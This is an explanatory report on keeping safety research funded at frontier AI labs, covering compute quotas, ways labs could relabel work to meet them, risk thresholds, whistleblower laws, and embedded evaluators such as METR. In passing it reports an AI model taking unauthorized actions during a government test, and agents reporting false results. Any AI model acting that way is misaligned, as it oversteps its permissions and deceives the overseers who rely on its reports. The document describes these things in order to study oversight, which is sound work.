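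Anthropic provides mixed evidence on whether a mission prevents capabilities work from crowding out safety work. Its published safety research nearly tripled in two years of very fast commercial growth, and it has invested heavily in interpretability, which has no obvious quick payoff. Capabilities work has therefore not reduced safety research. Safety's share of the company's resources may still have fallen, because its supply of chips almost certainly grew faster than its output of safety papers. Despite its mission, Anthropic also did not retain its promise to pause, the commitment that would have hurt the company most if it had ever had to keep it.

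Some of Anthropic's growth in safety research may have reduced safety research at other labs, since Leike and other researchers moved to Anthropic from OpenAI. If so, Anthropic has added less to the total amount of safety research than its own growth suggests.

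## Arrangements meant to keep the gains and limit the losses

Anthropic's founders set out to put safety first, but the company dropped its promise to pause. Several groups have therefore proposed rules that would hold even if a lab's leaders changed their minds. Some of these rules would reserve compute for safety work or give safety staff formal powers, while others would move part of the safety work to people the lab doesn't employ.

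### Reserving a share for safety

The most direct answer to crowding out is a ring-fenced budget, which is money or compute that managers may not move to another purpose. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. The proposed third would cover a wide range of work, including interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, reducing bias, and society's defenses against misuse.

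Safety received about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, so its share would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third. The gap in spending is probably smaller, because a budget also includes salaries. The call for a third didn't specify who would check the figures, and OpenAI's failed 20% promise shows that a promised share can mean little if nobody defines it.

In 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, worked out more of the details. They suggest that the US government require frontier labs to devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities research. They assume that side effects of the safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of compute to capabilities research would.

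Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a lab that cut its capabilities share from 50% to 5% would advance capabilities at about 32% of its former pace, or 45% with the side effects included. All the extra safety compute would come from capabilities research, which Gan finds to be the better source only under some conditions.

Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a constant compute share would delay progress mostly while models are still fairly weak. They would prefer more of the delay to come later, when the danger is greater and stronger models could help with alignment. A limit on risk, judged by outside assessors, could achieve that. But a government could misuse the assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute share would apply equally to every frontier lab.

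### How a lab could meet a quota by relabeling

Suppose a law requires a lab to use 20% of its research compute for safety. The lab uses 100 units a month, and before the law its managers would have counted 6 as safety research. They now look again at the other 94 to see which could also be counted.

| Work | Units | The lab's new label | Label under a strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 6 | Safety | Safety |
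| Testing models before release | 5 | Safety | Safety |
| Training agents not to report false results | 6 | Safety | Capabilities |
| Filtering training data | 3 | Safety | Capabilities |
| Building stronger models | 80 | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Safety's share | | 20% | 11% |

The lab has met the quota without reallocating any chips, and its managers can defend every label because honest reports and clean data serve both safety and capabilities.

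Greater use of AI agents could also fill the quota. If the lab's agents used 40 units of compute, monitoring them would take another 8 at the rate reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The lab could reasonably count those 8 toward the quota without doing any more safety research.

The strict rule in the table comes from Larsen and Dean, who count any work that advances capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. They want each lab to log all its computing jobs, classify them and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The lab would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it classified as having no capabilities benefit, and an outside auditor would check the report. Misreporting would carry more legal risk if the totals were part of the company's financial disclosures.

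Under this rule, the lab in the example would have to find 9 more units of safety work, but it would get no credit for training its agents to report honestly. A manager struggling to meet the quota might cut that training to fund a less useful study that counts.

Larsen and Dean think the basic version of their method couldn't withstand the pressure that an enforced slowdown would create. They argue that more checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the 4% that their sample disclosure allots to research without capabilities benefits. An auditor could then catch a lab that secretly devoted most of its chips to capabilities, but might miss one that halved its safety research. That matters less for their main goal, a 15% cap on capabilities compute. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI self-improvement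 by a year, which they expect to be too little unless a more durable policy follows.

Lifland and colleagues try to avoid the classification problem by requiring publication. A lab could count compute toward the safety minimum only if it published the results and most of the code. It could still run capabilities experiments on that compute, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The lab in the example might be happy to publish its safety tests but would probably want to keep its data filters secret, so it would stop counting the filters as safety work.

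The minimum would start at 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if labs spent all of it on capabilities, and would rise to 25% if the results were good. Labs could keep some code private, such as code that reveals a model's design, and auditors could approve other exceptions. Labs could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

Publication has serious drawbacks, however. A lab might keep its production code out of safety experiments for fear of revealing it. Its researchers would then study systems less like the ones it sells and lose much of what they gain from working there. Publishing a capabilities finding also makes it available to less careful developers.

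### Moving resources when a threshold is crossed

A fixed minimum takes up the same resources whether or not the danger is close. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, instead proposes preparing to move resources later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would draw up risk thresholds with input from the labs. If automated AI research passed one, the government and companies would consider moving compute and researchers to safety research, to society's defenses, or to wider use of existing AI.

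Fist and colleagues illustrate the idea with an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and with a series of misalignment incidents that together cause a certain amount of harm. They don't think automated research justifies such a shift yet. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress could still accept the plan, since it has little downside if the thresholds are never reached.

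But crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of a shift, and several labs have already weakened firmer promises to pause. If a threshold were defined by harm, people would already have been harmed by the time a lab crossed it. The government would need to know quickly when a lab had crossed a threshold, and Fist and colleagues recommend placing CAISI staff inside the labs and giving the center at least $84 million a year.

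They also suggest that the government subsidize compute for the labs' alignment teams. This would help a team that is short of chips, unless the lab cut its own contribution by the same amount. If a lab gave its team 6 units and the government added 4, the lab could cut its share to 2, and the team would still have only 6.

Raising the safety share automatically at a set capability level would leave less to discuss. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, suggests that labs commit to using 25% of their compute for safety once a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The post cites a forecast that AI will surpass top human experts at about 210, so the extra research would have very little time to produce results before then. ptd admits that the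 commitment is not enough, but hopes it would set a precedent.

### Authority inside the lab

Compute doesn't help safety staff if managers can ignore the problems they find. Reporting to the board lets staff bypass an executive whose release schedule is at stake. OpenAI has a board committee for this purpose, but a board can act on a warning only if it has enough support, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023.

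Legal protection helps staff take concerns outside the lab. Fist and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 protects employees who report work they reasonably believe creates a catastrophic danger. They support a 2025 federal whistleblower bill that would strengthen such protections. They also favor parts of the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require labs to explain how they review risks before using a model internally and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These laws would help outsiders learn about a problem, but they wouldn't give a safety researcher the power to stop a release.

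A lab would find it harder to hide an embarrassing result if its researchers had a right to publish. The terms under which METR reviews Anthropic's work are a possible model. Anthropic may remove confidential information, but METR may disclose that it did so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. A lab could offer its own researchers the same terms, though some might never use the right because they would still need the lab's approval for raises and promotions.

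The third internal measure is to name one person who can delay a release or withdraw a model. Lifland and colleagues give the example of an official who responds to signs of misaligned behavior and can remove a model from internal use. Responsibility would be clearer than in a committee, where each member can wait for someone else to object. But if the chief executive can dismiss this person at will, the person may lose that power when it matters most. The technical authority that the Columbia board proposed would have been stronger because the shuttle program wouldn't have controlled its budget.

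An official's power to hold up a release might be more useful if it were limited. An official who could impose a two-week delay without anyone's permission might use that power more readily than one who could only block a release indefinitely. The board could then decide on any longer delay.

### Research outside the lab

Doing safety research outside the lab reduces the influence of an employer that profits from capabilities work. As in the rented-access example, how much research is lost depends on how good the outside researchers' access is.

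| Arrangement | Access | Pay | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Unreleased models, training records and colleagues | Salary and often equity | Low | Can influence the next training run |
| Fellowship at a lab | Mentors and some lab resources, often with open models | Temporary | Low to moderate | Fast for small projects |
| Nonprofit or university | Open models and whatever labs agree to lend | Grants and donations | High if labs don't fund it | Fast on open models, slow when a lab must approve access |
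| Government institute | Voluntary or required by law | Public salary | High from labs, less from politicians | Depends on access agreements |
| Embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's | From donors, government or the lab | Depends on who pays and who can end the access | Faster to investigate, slower to publish |

The people best qualified to evaluate a frontier model could often earn equity by helping to build one. An outside evaluator who accepted that equity would have a financial stake in the result. Donors can make up some of the difference in pay. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

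Researchers outside the labs are also getting more compute. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the support averages about $50 million a year for five years. At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent roughly 2,900 H100s around the clock, more than the 1,000 to 2,000 that OpenAI's Superalignment team may have had. But researchers across the country would share them, and having chips wouldn't give them access to unreleased models. Nvidia also profits when labs grow, so its support isn't fully independent of the industry's interests.

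Fellowships let newcomers work at a lab without a permanent job. The research can be good: Anthropic's program produced the improved Jacobian lens and the study of single neurons. But a fellow who hopes to be hired has a reason not to embarrass the lab. Government institutes avoid that particular pressure. For example, the UK AI Security Institute published an account of Anthropic's model taking unauthorized actions during one of its tests.

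Outside reviewers have had trouble getting enough information from closed labs. For a review of Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. Its later report on risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta relied on a questionnaire. A METR employee writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the evaluators had to justify each question in advance and that company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group at METR could see all the material. When more people could discuss it, they raised many new considerations.

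### Evaluators who work inside the company

Labs that embed outsiders are trying to combine an employee's access with an outsider's independence. Bengio and colleagues had already urged regulators to require on-site access for auditors from the start of a model's development, including access to its weights and permission to train it further. In October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily gave METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI invited METR and three other groups the next month.

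IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and about the same internal access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Anthropic can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information from its reports, but it can't veto them.

The first results suggest that METR is willing to disagree in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when the company had good reason to want a favorable report.

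The review appeared on November 5, nearly four months after the date of the models it covered, whereas in-house staff can sometimes act on a finding within days. METR may have told Anthropic its concerns earlier, but the public couldn't act on them until the review appeared.

Readers also have to take some of the conclusions on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said the information could speed up other developers, which is a sensible concern, and METR could still state its main conclusions freely. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

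SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the labs to be a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab employees. Its public disagreement with Anthropic counts somewhat against this objection. SE Gyges's point that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but banks don't have that power over their examiners.

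Payment is a greater concern with Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it is in a similar position to an auditor who sells consulting. Its size may make it less dependent on any one client, but it has a commercial interest in customers trusting AI.

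Outside access also creates security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole an access key for public AI models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A lab that gives several evaluators access has to rely on the security of each one.

Even a well-paid, fully independent evaluator with full access would have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but an AI evaluator often has to judge whether the company's own rules make sense. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of the evidence itself,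 so that other scientists can help work out the standards.
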